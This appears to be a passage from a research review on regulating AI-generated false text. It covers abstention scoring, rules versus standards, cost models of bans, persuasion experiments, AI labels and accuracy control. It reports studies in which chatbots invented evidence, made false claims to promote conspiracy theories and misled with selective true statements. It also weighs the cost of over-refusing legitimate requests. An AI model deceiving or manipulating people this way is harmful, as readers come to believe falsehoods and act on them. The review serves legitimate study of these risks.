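Since 1 − *t* is positive, this is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. The best policy is therefore to answer when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain when it is below it. The table shows the results for an answer that is 80 percent likely to be right.

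| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.)

Stating the penalty can also change which improvements look worth making. In an experiment for the *Nature* paper, four leading models of late 2025 wrote two answers to each question and abstained if the two were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, because some of the answers it withheld were right. With a stated penalty of 1, the same procedure raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55.

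### Where the threshold comes from

The setting can determine *t*, which the formula leaves open. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the matching threshold is *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai and colleagues give the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests assistants that answer questions from a knowledge base, uses a penalty of 4, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

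If a wrong answer about treatment does the migraine patient 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, *L* is 19 and the threshold is 0.95. The threshold can be lower if someone will check the text. If the same answer goes to a pharmacist who catches nine errors in ten before any patient sees them, *L* falls to 1.9 and the threshold to about 0.66. A single accuracy standard for both uses would be too lax for the patient or too strict for the pharmacist.

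This is a good argument for letting the standard vary with the setting, but it leaves open who should choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues think that penalties should ideally reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. They accept thresholds that may be arbitrary, as long as they are stated in the question. That works in a test, but patients don't tell a chatbot to answer only if it is 95 percent sure. The company behind a medical chatbot could choose a threshold for them, but a general chatbot would have to infer the stakes from the conversation.

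A model may also fail to follow a threshold it is given. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. The four leading models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they would all have scored higher by never answering. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that smaller open models barely responded to the threshold's value. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed it by less than one percentage point. Training on thresholds doesn't always solve this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which a model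 trained with varying thresholds hallucinated at about the same rate at every threshold.

### No threshold for fiction

Setting a very low threshold doesn't work for a novel, because no threshold gives a statement that is certain to be false a higher expected score than refusing to write it. When the crooked executive says that loravexine cut migraine days by 38 percent, *q* = 0 and the expected score is −*t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75 the sentence loses 3 points. At *t* = 0 it scores zero, the same as a refusal.

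Kalai and colleagues mention fiction only in a parenthesis, as a case where confident falsehoods are appropriate. Their definition of an error is based only on the prompt and the reply, so it doesn't cover the harm caused if a trainee fact-checker posts the practice paragraph on a patient forum. A true but misleading answer can also get full marks.

These limits are reasonable for a theory about factual questions. But they mean that someone must decide whether a text is a sincere assertion before scoring it, and a threshold does not help with that decision.

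### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a related choice, between what legal theorists call rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives. A law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterward whether the driver's speed was unreasonable.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to work through the cases in advance. Standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding what they may do and for those who judge them afterwards. The choice often depends on how frequently the law will apply.

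Suppose a journal needs 500 hours to write a detailed rule on generated text and then six minutes to apply it to each submission. A standard of "responsible use" takes 50 hours to write and an hour to apply to each submission. The rule takes 450 more hours to write but saves 54 minutes per submission, so it makes up the difference after 500 submissions.

Kaplow's argument that frequent cases favour rules depends on each judgement being expensive, as it is in court. A model that already reads every request can consider its purpose with little extra computation, so frequency counts for less, even though a popular chatbot gets far more than 500 requests. But a novelist still can't easily know in advance whether a chatbot will treat a scene as "harmful fabrication". Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is, and this still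 favours rules.

Rapid change favours standards over rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Kaplow's analysis to technology law and argues that the clarity of rules becomes a disadvantage when technology changes quickly, because rules are expensive to rewrite. A rule drafted in 2023 for chatbots that rarely gave sources would be a poor fit for many current chatbots.

Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is. A rule need not be a blanket restriction, though the two are easy to confuse. "No invented trials in replies to people asking about their own treatment" is a rule, since its drafters have settled what it forbids, but it is also context-sensitive. A regulator who distrusts open-ended judgement can therefore write a detailed rule instead of a blanket one.

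### The cost of a ban and the cost of judgement

Competition authorities also have to choose between banning a business practice outright and examining its effects case by case. Katsoulacos and Ulph (2009), in *On optimal legal standards for competition policy*, derive the conditions under which examining each case works better. A similar but much simpler model, with numbers that are only illustrative, can compare restrictions on invented text.

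In a simple model, a chatbot receives requests for invented trial reports. A share *p* of the requests are harmful, and each causes harm *h* if the chatbot complies. The rest are legitimate, and each is worth *b* to the user if the chatbot complies. A chatbot that judges each request refuses a share *s* of the harmful ones, its detection rate, and mistakenly refuses a share *f* of the legitimate ones. Each decision reduces the net benefit by *d*.

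| Policy | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| No rule | *ph* |
| Perfect ban | (1 − *p*)*b* |
| Case-by-case judgement | *p*(1 − *s*)*h* + (1 − *p*)*fb* + *d* |

Judgement costs less than a ban when

*h* < [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b* − *d*] / [*p*(1 − *s*)].

Let *b* = 1, so that *h* is the number of legitimate uses whose combined value equals the harm from one bad use. Let *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.01. If 2 percent of requests are harmful, 1,000 requests include 20 harmful ones and 980 legitimate ones. A ban loses all 980 legitimate uses. Judgement lets 4 harmful requests through, refuses 49 legitimate ones and uses resources worth another 10. Its total loss is 4*h* + 59, which is less than the ban's 980 as long as *h* is below about 230.

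If 60 percent of requests are harmful, as might happen on a service that writes customer reviews in bulk, a ban loses only 400 legitimate uses per 1,000 requests. Judgement lets through 120 harmful requests, for a total loss of 120*h* + 30, which is smaller than the ban's only if *h* is below about 3.1.

The detection rate is the least reliable part of case-by-case judgement, because users can lie about their purpose. If enough of them do, *s* might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. If 2 percent of requests are harmful, 14 out of 20 harmful requests then get through, and the limit on *h* drops from about 230 to about 66.

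| Harmful share *p* | Detection rate *s* | No rule is cheapest | Judgement is cheapest | A ban is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | *h* below 3.7 | *h* from 3.7 to 230 | *h* above 230 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | *h* below 0.06 | *h* from 0.06 to 3.1 | *h* above 3.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | *h* below 9.8 | *h* from 9.8 to 66 | *h* above 66 |

Over-refusal matters less when judgement is compared with a ban than when it is compared with having no rule, because a ban refuses every legitimate request. If the chatbot wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate requests instead of one in twenty, judgement would still do better than a ban for any *h* up to about 181 in the first case. The same change would raise the level of harm at which judgement becomes better than having no rule from 3.7 to about 16.

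When people do the judging, the effort of deciding can also determine whether a ban is better. A *d* of 0.01 might suit a chatbot, but suppose the editor's time spent on each request is worth half as much as a legitimate use, so that *d* = 0.5. With 2 percent of requests harmful, the limit falls from 230 to about 108. With 60 percent harmful, a ban is better than case-by-case judgement at any level of harm. An overworked journal might therefore sensibly ban something that a chatbot should consider case by case.

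*Optimal Legal Standards for Competition Policy Revisited* (Seifert, 2020) extends a model by Katsoulacos and Ulph and shows that case-by-case assessment never leads to higher error costs than an outright ban if the regulator makes optimal statistical decisions. These figures don't contradict that result, because the chatbot in the example doesn't decide optimally. Its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same however high the stakes are, whereas an ideal judge facing enormous harm would refuse on slight suspicion. If the evidence were useless, that judge would refuse everyone, which amounts to a ban plus the cost of deciding. The case for a ban therefore depends on judges being expensive or not becoming strict enough as the stakes rise. Whether today's models adjust in this way is an empirical question.

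A company can also use different policies on different services. Suppose it runs a fiction service where 2 percent of requests are harmful and a review service where 60 percent are. Each gets 1,000 requests, and *h* is 50 on both. The total loss is 1,380 if the company bans invented text on both services and 6,289 if it judges every request on both. If it bans invented text on the review service and judges each request on the fiction service, the loss falls to 659. This overall policy is context-sensitive, even though the ban is absolute for anyone using the review service.

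### Bans that people evade

So far the ban has stopped every harmful request. In practice some people will reword the request, use another company's model or run an open one at home. If a share *v* of harmful requests succeeds anyway, the ban costs *pvh* + (1 − *p*)*b*. As long as *v* is smaller than 1 − *s*, the limit on *h* becomes

[(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b* − *d*] / [*p*(1 − *s* − *v*)].

With *p* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.8, an evasion rate of 10 percent doubles the limit from about 230 to about 460. At 20 percent, the ban lets through as many harmful requests as judgement does while refusing all the legitimate ones, so judgement is better at any level of harm. But if lying users have already pushed the detection rate down to 0.3, a 20 percent evasion rate only raises the limit from 66 to 92, so the ban can still be better than judgement.

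Legitimate users get around bans too. A novelist can switch to another chatbot or write the paragraph by hand, so the ban does less harm than the formula implies. It does more harm than implied if the substitute is worse, which was The Decoder's worry about stopping Galactica.

### The missing measurements

Nobody appears to have measured *p*, *h* or *b* for invented text. A company can count requests for fake trial reports, but it seldom learns what people did with the reports, so it can't tell what share led to harm. Estimates of *h* would have to include the gradual damage to shared knowledge that Wachter and colleagues describe. The value of a legitimate use is no easier to measure, since a refusal might delay one novelist by a minute and make an instructor abandon a whole exercise.

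Researchers have measured refusals of harmful and legitimate requests on prompts written for tests, but those figures don't give *s* and *f* for real users, who can learn which cover stories work. The evasion rate *v* is even harder to measure, because a company that bans something can't see who obtained it elsewhere. The only input a company could look up is the cost of an automated decision.

These gaps are wide enough to change the answer. Moving *p* from 0.02 to 0.6 cuts the limit on *h* by a factor of about 75, and people who disagree about bans may simply be assuming different values of *p*. A company could narrow the range by asking the users behind a random sample of requests what they did with the text, although scammers would presumably lie in their answers too.

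## Experiments on how readers respond to misleading text and labels

Misleading text usually causes harm because readers believe it, and belief is easier to measure than harm. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a claim, have them read a text or talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. The results bear on two possible rules, one requiring a model to use only true claims and another requiring generated text to carry a label.

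### Chatbots that argue about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They compared the opinions of people who had talked to one of 19 language models with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The model tried to persuade each person of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations typically lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, averaged across conditions. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

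GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) say in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that most earlier trials of false generated text, including work on propaganda, used fixed passages. Because of this, they think the review they summarise, which covers 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, probably understates the effect of chatbots.

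The model was most persuasive when instructed to present plenty of facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

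Many of these claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 percent of its claims met that standard, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

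This doesn't establish that the false claims caused the persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards this explanation, partly because Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, became no more persuasive when they told it to use fabricated information. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, which is half a claim in a conversation with twenty claims. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, that would add only about 0.15 points, far too little for the experiment to detect. Their better evidence is that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

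The experiment also measured support for policies. A person can start to support a policy without believing any of the false statistics offered in its favour, so we can't tell from the results how many false beliefs the chatbots caused.

### A direct test of a truth rule

Conspiracy theories make a better test because most of them are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. Every participant discussed their theory with the chatbot, so there was no control group. For a baseline, the researchers relied on earlier experiments in which people who chatted with the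 AI about something else barely changed their minds.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. The third added an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The fourth randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four leading models of the time and told the models they could invent evidence. The table gives the results when the chatbot was told to argue for the theory.

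| Model | Average change in belief (points) | Claims that were false (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6 |

When GPT-4o argued against the theory, it lowered belief by 12.1, 12.9 and 11.0 points in the first three experiments, which are statistically indistinguishable results. The truth rule therefore reduced the chatbot's power to promote a conspiracy theory by almost two-thirds but had little or no effect on its power to refute one. This is probably the best experimental evidence for the narrow duty that Evans and colleagues proposed.

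The rule worked in two ways. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model never made the case for the theory and often drifted into arguing against it after it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did make the case, belief rose by between 7 and 8 points, 64 percent of the ordinary version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the smaller overall effect largely to the model's failure to follow its instructions, but by their own figures, weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much.

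The rest of the effect is a problem for any rule that checks claims one at a time. Some of it may come from the 6 percent of claims that were still false. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. A chatbot can palter, or mislead with true statements, by listing real government cover-ups and leaving out the evidence about the alleged one under discussion.

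Claude raised belief in the theory at least as much as Gemini or Grok did, although the share of its claims that were false was about half as large. GPT-5.2, the fourth model, argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it and declined in another 15.6 percent, which protected the participants. The experiment did not test whether GPT-5.2 would also refuse to write the same argument for a character in a novel, which matters for choosing between blanket and context-sensitive restrictions.

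Participants were bad at noticing that a chatbot had misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of the arguments for the conspiracy theory 4.1 out of 5 and the arguments against it 3.8. They also found the chatbot that promoted the theory more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be partly because they liked being agreed with, since they had all picked theories they thought might be true.

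Correction worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But these participants got a personal rebuttal of the exact claims they had heard, within minutes of hearing them, and a patient who reads about loravexine on a forum will not.

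In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, the proportion rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of those increases was statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe, perhaps because spreading nonsense damages their reputation. If so, measures of private belief overstate how widely a falsehood will spread.

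### Whether an AI label makes text less persuasive

A label gives readers information about a text without changing the text itself. The usual label identifies the text as AI-written, and some laws now require such a label. Supporters hope it will make readers more careful.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written raised it by 0.1 points more than unlabelled ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from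 −1.7 to 2.0. The AI label could therefore have reduced the effect by a little under a fifth, but probably not by much more. It also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Of those who saw the AI label, 95 percent accepted it, so this result was not due to people missing or disbelieving the label. The wording may have mattered, though, because "expert AI model" is flattering and a blunter description might have put readers off. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

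The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand, so their experiment shows that an AI label doesn't stop people from being persuaded by accurate text, and it isn't obvious that a label should. The experiment doesn't show whether the label would help against a false message.

Earlier results on labels were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. It also cites work in which disclosure had little effect if the message suited the reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's opinion of a message doesn't reliably predict whether it changes their minds, which may explain some of the disagreement.

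### Labels on true text

An AI label doesn't depend on whether a text is true, so it could make readers doubt true text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested this in two experiments with 4,976 participants. In the first, Americans saw 16 news headlines without a named source. Half were true and half false, and each half included some headlines written by ChatGPT and some written by people. Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. One group saw no labels, three saw AI labels applied with varying reliability, and a fifth saw the false headlines labelled as false.

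The AI label lowered ratings by 2.7 percentage points, and the "false" label lowered them by 9.3. The AI label's effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and for headlines written by people and by ChatGPT. So readers did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false", but the label did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

The second experiment, with participants in the US and the UK, explains why. The label had no significant effect on participants who were told either that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings only among those who were given no definition and those who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Readers who see a label without a definition apparently assume that AI did everything.

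Other experiments suggest that AI labels can make misinformation more credible. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a test in which 433 people rated science posts in the style of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. A notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI" made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, so the notice makes a blunt false claim more convincing, while a nuanced true explanation loses the authority of a human expert. Li and Yang (2024) likewise found that AI labels could slightly raise both the perceived accuracy of misinformation and people's willingness to share it.

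It's hard to say which result would hold on a given platform. The Weibo test used only eight posts, and health rumours differ from political headlines. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that the effects of labels swing widely with their design, wording, timing and source, and that a badly made label can have no effect or backfire. They found steadier results for short explanations given beforehand, which tell people how AI systems produce text and that these systems make mistakes. Such explanations reduced the credibility of misinformation by between 0.17 and 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate amount. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.)

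### "Made by AI" or "misleading"

Readers distinguish between labels for AI-made content and labels for misleading content. Eastwood, in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, describes a survey by Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand of more than 5,100 people in the US, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person got one of nine terms and decided which of 20 descriptions of content it fitted. People applied "AI generated" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading, and applied "deepfake" and "manipulated" to misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. They didn't clearly associate "synthetic" or "not real" with either. Some terms were understood differently across languages. Chinese speakers, for example, took "artificial" to imply that a human had been involved.

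People can understand what a label means and still draw further conclusions from it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans, using social media posts with AI-made images that fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a "manipulated" label by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23. The AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post, while the other two reduced sharing. In the second experiment, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. People who saw only the AI label said it helped them somewhat to judge whether the post was true, even though the label doesn't indicate that.

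All of these posts were misleading and contained images, so the experiment didn't test how the labels would affect accurate text. For a rough comparison using Altay and Gilardi's figures, suppose a news site carries 100 generated headlines, of which 90 are true and 10 false. Labeling them all as AI-generated would lower each rating by 2.7 points, a total of 27 points for the false headlines and 243 for the true ones. Labeling only the 10 false headlines as "false" would lower their ratings by a total of 93 points. Even if fact-checkers found only three of the ten, the total would be 28 points, about the same reduction for false headlines as the blanket label produces, without lowering the ratings of true ones.

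The blanket label has practical advantages that the calculation leaves out. Software can attach it as soon as a model writes the text, while fact-checkers need time, make mistakes and have to decide what is true. It also tells readers that a machine wrote the text, which they may want to know about a condolence letter even if every word is accurate. But labelling everything protects readers from misleading text less well than labelling only the misleading text, and it does more unintended harm.

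Germani (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, makes a similar objection, that AI labels don't indicate whether content is true and may stigmatise legitimate uses. Germani also worries that readers will trust unlabelled content too much. Altay and Gilardi tested for this and found no sign of it in either experiment. Readers rated unlabelled headlines about the same whether or not other headlines had labels. People who see labels every day for years might come to respond differently.

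### Hiding doubtful passages or pointing them out

A label on a whole article is too broad when most of the article is right. A chatbot could instead mark the passages that may be wrong, or leave them out. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared these options in an experiment on 148 employees of their company. Participants played journalists writing about obscure people with the help of biographies by ChatGPT. On average, 43 percent of the facts in a biography were wrong. After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article to check.

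One group read the biographies unchanged. For the others, the researchers highlighted the false parts in orange, highlighted the true parts in blue, replaced the false parts with "[..]", or made the false parts vaguer. For instance, a false claim that someone moved to Paris in 1950 might become a claim that they moved to another country in the 1950s.

| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgements (percent) | Checked Wikipedia (percent) |
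|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.2 | 78 | 58 |
| False parts highlighted | 3.2 | 66 | 37 |
| True parts highlighted | 3.3 | 78 | 60 |
| False parts removed | 3.9 | 86 | 59 |
| False parts made vague | 3.9 | 90 | 56 |

People whose system hid its errors trusted it significantly more than any other group did. They also judged more statements correctly than people who saw the errors highlighted. They did better than people who saw the unchanged text too, but that difference could be chance, since each group had only about 30 people. The poor result for highlighting is surprising, because an orange mark on a false claim should help readers recognise that it is false. Perhaps some readers took the colour for emphasis, or assumed that the marks meant they didn't need to check the text themselves. The drop in Wikipedia visits fits the second explanation but was not statistically significant.

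Li, Yi and Chen's accuracy paradox predicts that people stop checking a system when it becomes more reliable. There was no sign of that in this experiment, where readers of the cleaned-up biographies opened Wikipedia about as often as readers of the originals. But four short tasks with a link on the page may not have given readers enough time to become complacent.

The largest caveat is that human annotators had already checked every fact, so the system had an exact record of what was false. A real model would sometimes delete a true statement and keep a false one, and readers of the edited answer would have no orange marks to make them suspicious. Participants also knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they couldn't notice what had been removed, but a patient might care a great deal about a missing side effect. Do and Geyer say that their findings don't apply to high-stakes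 decisions that need human oversight, and that a programmer may prefer to see doubtful code in order to fix it. The best way to present uncertain text therefore probably depends on who will use it.

### Outside the survey

Most of these experiments paid people for their attention, whereas someone spreading propaganda has to find an audience first. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will choose to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. Labels also depend on attention, and some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. Far more people would presumably overlook it in a crowded feed.

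Wittenberg and colleagues also measured what people said they would share, which they expect to correlate with what people actually share but not match it exactly. They measured beliefs a few minutes after the label appeared, so they can't say how quickly its effect fades or whether people stop noticing a label they see many times a day.

Some of these differences may make the danger look smaller than it is. A single conversation can't show how a chatbot might affect someone who talks to it every evening for a year. Costello and colleagues studied undecided people, so their results don't show how far the same chatbot would entrench a believer. None of these experiments followed people to a decision with consequences, such as whether to take a drug. Belief is only part of reliance, and an undecided reader may act on a weak belief if they have little to lose by doing so.

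Every experiment described here also presented its text as a sincere assertion, and none gave the same false paragraph to some readers as fiction and to others as fact. They therefore show how labels and truth rules work when readers expect the truth, but not how much of the harm disappears when readers don't.

### Which false posts people want removed

Public opinion affects whether people will accept a restriction, though it can't settle whether the restriction works. Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, asked 2,564 Americans in late 2021 to act as moderators. Each judged 16 invented cases of an account posting misinformation about an election, vaccines, the Holocaust or climate change. The researchers randomly varied who ran the account, its politics, its number of followers, whether the posts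 were completely false or only misleading, whether it had posted misinformation before, and what harm had followed. Varying these features together let them estimate the effect of each one separately.

On every topic, a majority wanted to remove the posts, from 58 percent for climate change denial to 71 percent for Holocaust denial. Severe harm, such as deaths, made removal 9 percentage points more likely than no harm, and a repeat offence added 4 points. Both had larger effects on account suspension, with severe harm making it 19 points more likely and a repeat offence 17. Republicans were about evenly split on removal for three of the topics and mostly opposed it for climate change denial, while only a small minority of Democrats wanted to leave posts up.

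These preferences are partly context-sensitive. People cared about consequences and about the offender's record, much as courts do. But they cared little about the number of followers, although a false post does more harm when more people see it. They also distinguished little between falsehood and misleading framing, a distinction Evans and colleagues treated as crucial. Severe harm added only 9 points to already high support for removal, so most participants who favoured removal would probably have favoured it for harmless posts too. They might have felt differently about satire or fiction, which the scenarios did not include.

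Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with AI-generated text. *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2026) extends the work on public support, but it covers measures against misinformation in general. The closest evidence on AI comes from Altay and Gilardi, whose participants mostly favoured labelling false news as false and AI-generated news as AI-generated. They wanted the AI label most when AI had written a whole article, but on average they also wanted it for lesser uses. If newsrooms followed these preferences without explaining the label, readers would give lower ratings to articles that a journalist had written and AI had only lightly edited.

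## Tests of whether models can match accuracy to the setting

A model that applies a context-sensitive rule has to recognise the setting and then meet the standard of accuracy that setting requires. Researchers mostly test these two skills separately and rarely test them on fabricated text, so much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as requests about hacking or explosives.

### Asking for a level of accuracy

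Matching accuracy to the setting is easiest for a model when the user states the standard. *The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, in Communications of the ACM, had earlier suggested that users might one day set their own balance between coherence and novelty. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar for facts in *Factuality on Demand* and called it Factuality-Controlled Generation. A user asks for someone's biography and adds an instruction to output information that the model is, for example, 90 percent confident about. The answer meets the target if at least 90 percent of its facts are correct.

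Nobody had a stock of answers written to different targets, so Gong and colleagues built one from a model's own answers. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and followed these steps:

1. Mistral writes a biography with no instruction about accuracy.
2. GPT-4 splits the biography into separate facts.
3. Mistral gets each fact back with the question of whether it is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" counts as its confidence.
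4. The program deletes facts, starting with the least confident, until the share that Wikipedia supports reaches the target.
5. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into a paragraph, keeping the original phrasing where it can.

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and Wikipedia supports seven. If the two least confident claims are both false, deleting them leaves seven correct claims out of eight, or 87.5 percent, which meets an 80 percent target. A 100 percent target also requires deleting the third false claim, along with any true ones that Mistral was less sure of.

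Repeating this for targets from 10 to 100 percent gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people. Gong and colleagues trained Mistral on them so that it would leave out doubtful facts from the start, without a deletion step or access to Wikipedia. They then tested it on biographies of 183 other people. Adherence is the percentage of biographies that met the target.

| Version of Mistral | Target 80 percent | Target 90 percent | Target 100 percent |
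|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Instruction only | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Instruction and training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

The instruction alone did not help. Training did, but at the 80 percent target it only raised the number of biographies that met the target from about 29 to 34, which could easily be chance. The gain at 100 percent is much more convincing. Oddly, the trained model met the 100 percent target more often than the two easier ones, although a fully correct biography meets all three. Someone who wanted 80 percent accuracy would have done better to ask for 100 percent, though the answer would presumably have been shorter.

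A one-sentence biography can be perfectly accurate but contain little information, so Gong and colleagues also scored informativeness. In their introduction, they define this as the number of verified facts relative to the answer's length, but in their metrics section they count all facts, "whether correct or not". Under the second definition, a model can raise its score by making things up. The trained model gave somewhat more information than the untrained one at similar levels of accuracy, though the two curves are close.

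A user who asked for only correct facts still got at least one wrong fact more than three quarters of the time. That would be no use to the migraine patient. A larger model with web search should do much better, but Gong and colleagues did not test the method on one. A low target would not help a novelist either, because at 10 percent the training examples are mostly Mistral's ordinary biographies, including their usual mistakes.

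### Whether fewer hallucinations mean duller stories

A company could apply the same remedies for hallucination to every conversation if greater accuracy did not make models less useful to novelists. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three remedies on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They expected all three to make the models less creative. The table shows the change in "divergent" creativity, the variety or novelty of a model's output.

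| Remedy | How it works | Programming problems | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises | Up 2 to 4 percent for two models and up to 12.5 percent for the smallest; no clear change for Mistral | Up about 2 to 8 percent |
| DoLa | Software subtracts the predictions of the model's early layers from those of its late ones | Mostly down 0.5 to 2.5 percent | Down about 2 to 8 percent |
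| Retrieval | The model gets relevant documents before it answers | Between −5 and +3 percent, with no pattern | Not tested |

These are small changes in rough measures. The score for stories counts how many short word sequences are unique, and the score for programs counts techniques absent from about 30 human solutions, whether or not the program works. Retrieval may have had no effect only because the tutorials the system retrieved were a poor match for the programming puzzles.

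Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, found a trade-off between story-writing and factual accuracy in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one small component at a time with its average value, which removes whatever that component adds to a particular text. They picked the ten components whose loss hurt story-writing scores most. Disabling several of these improved the models' answers to trivia and search-engine questions far more than disabling randomly chosen components did.

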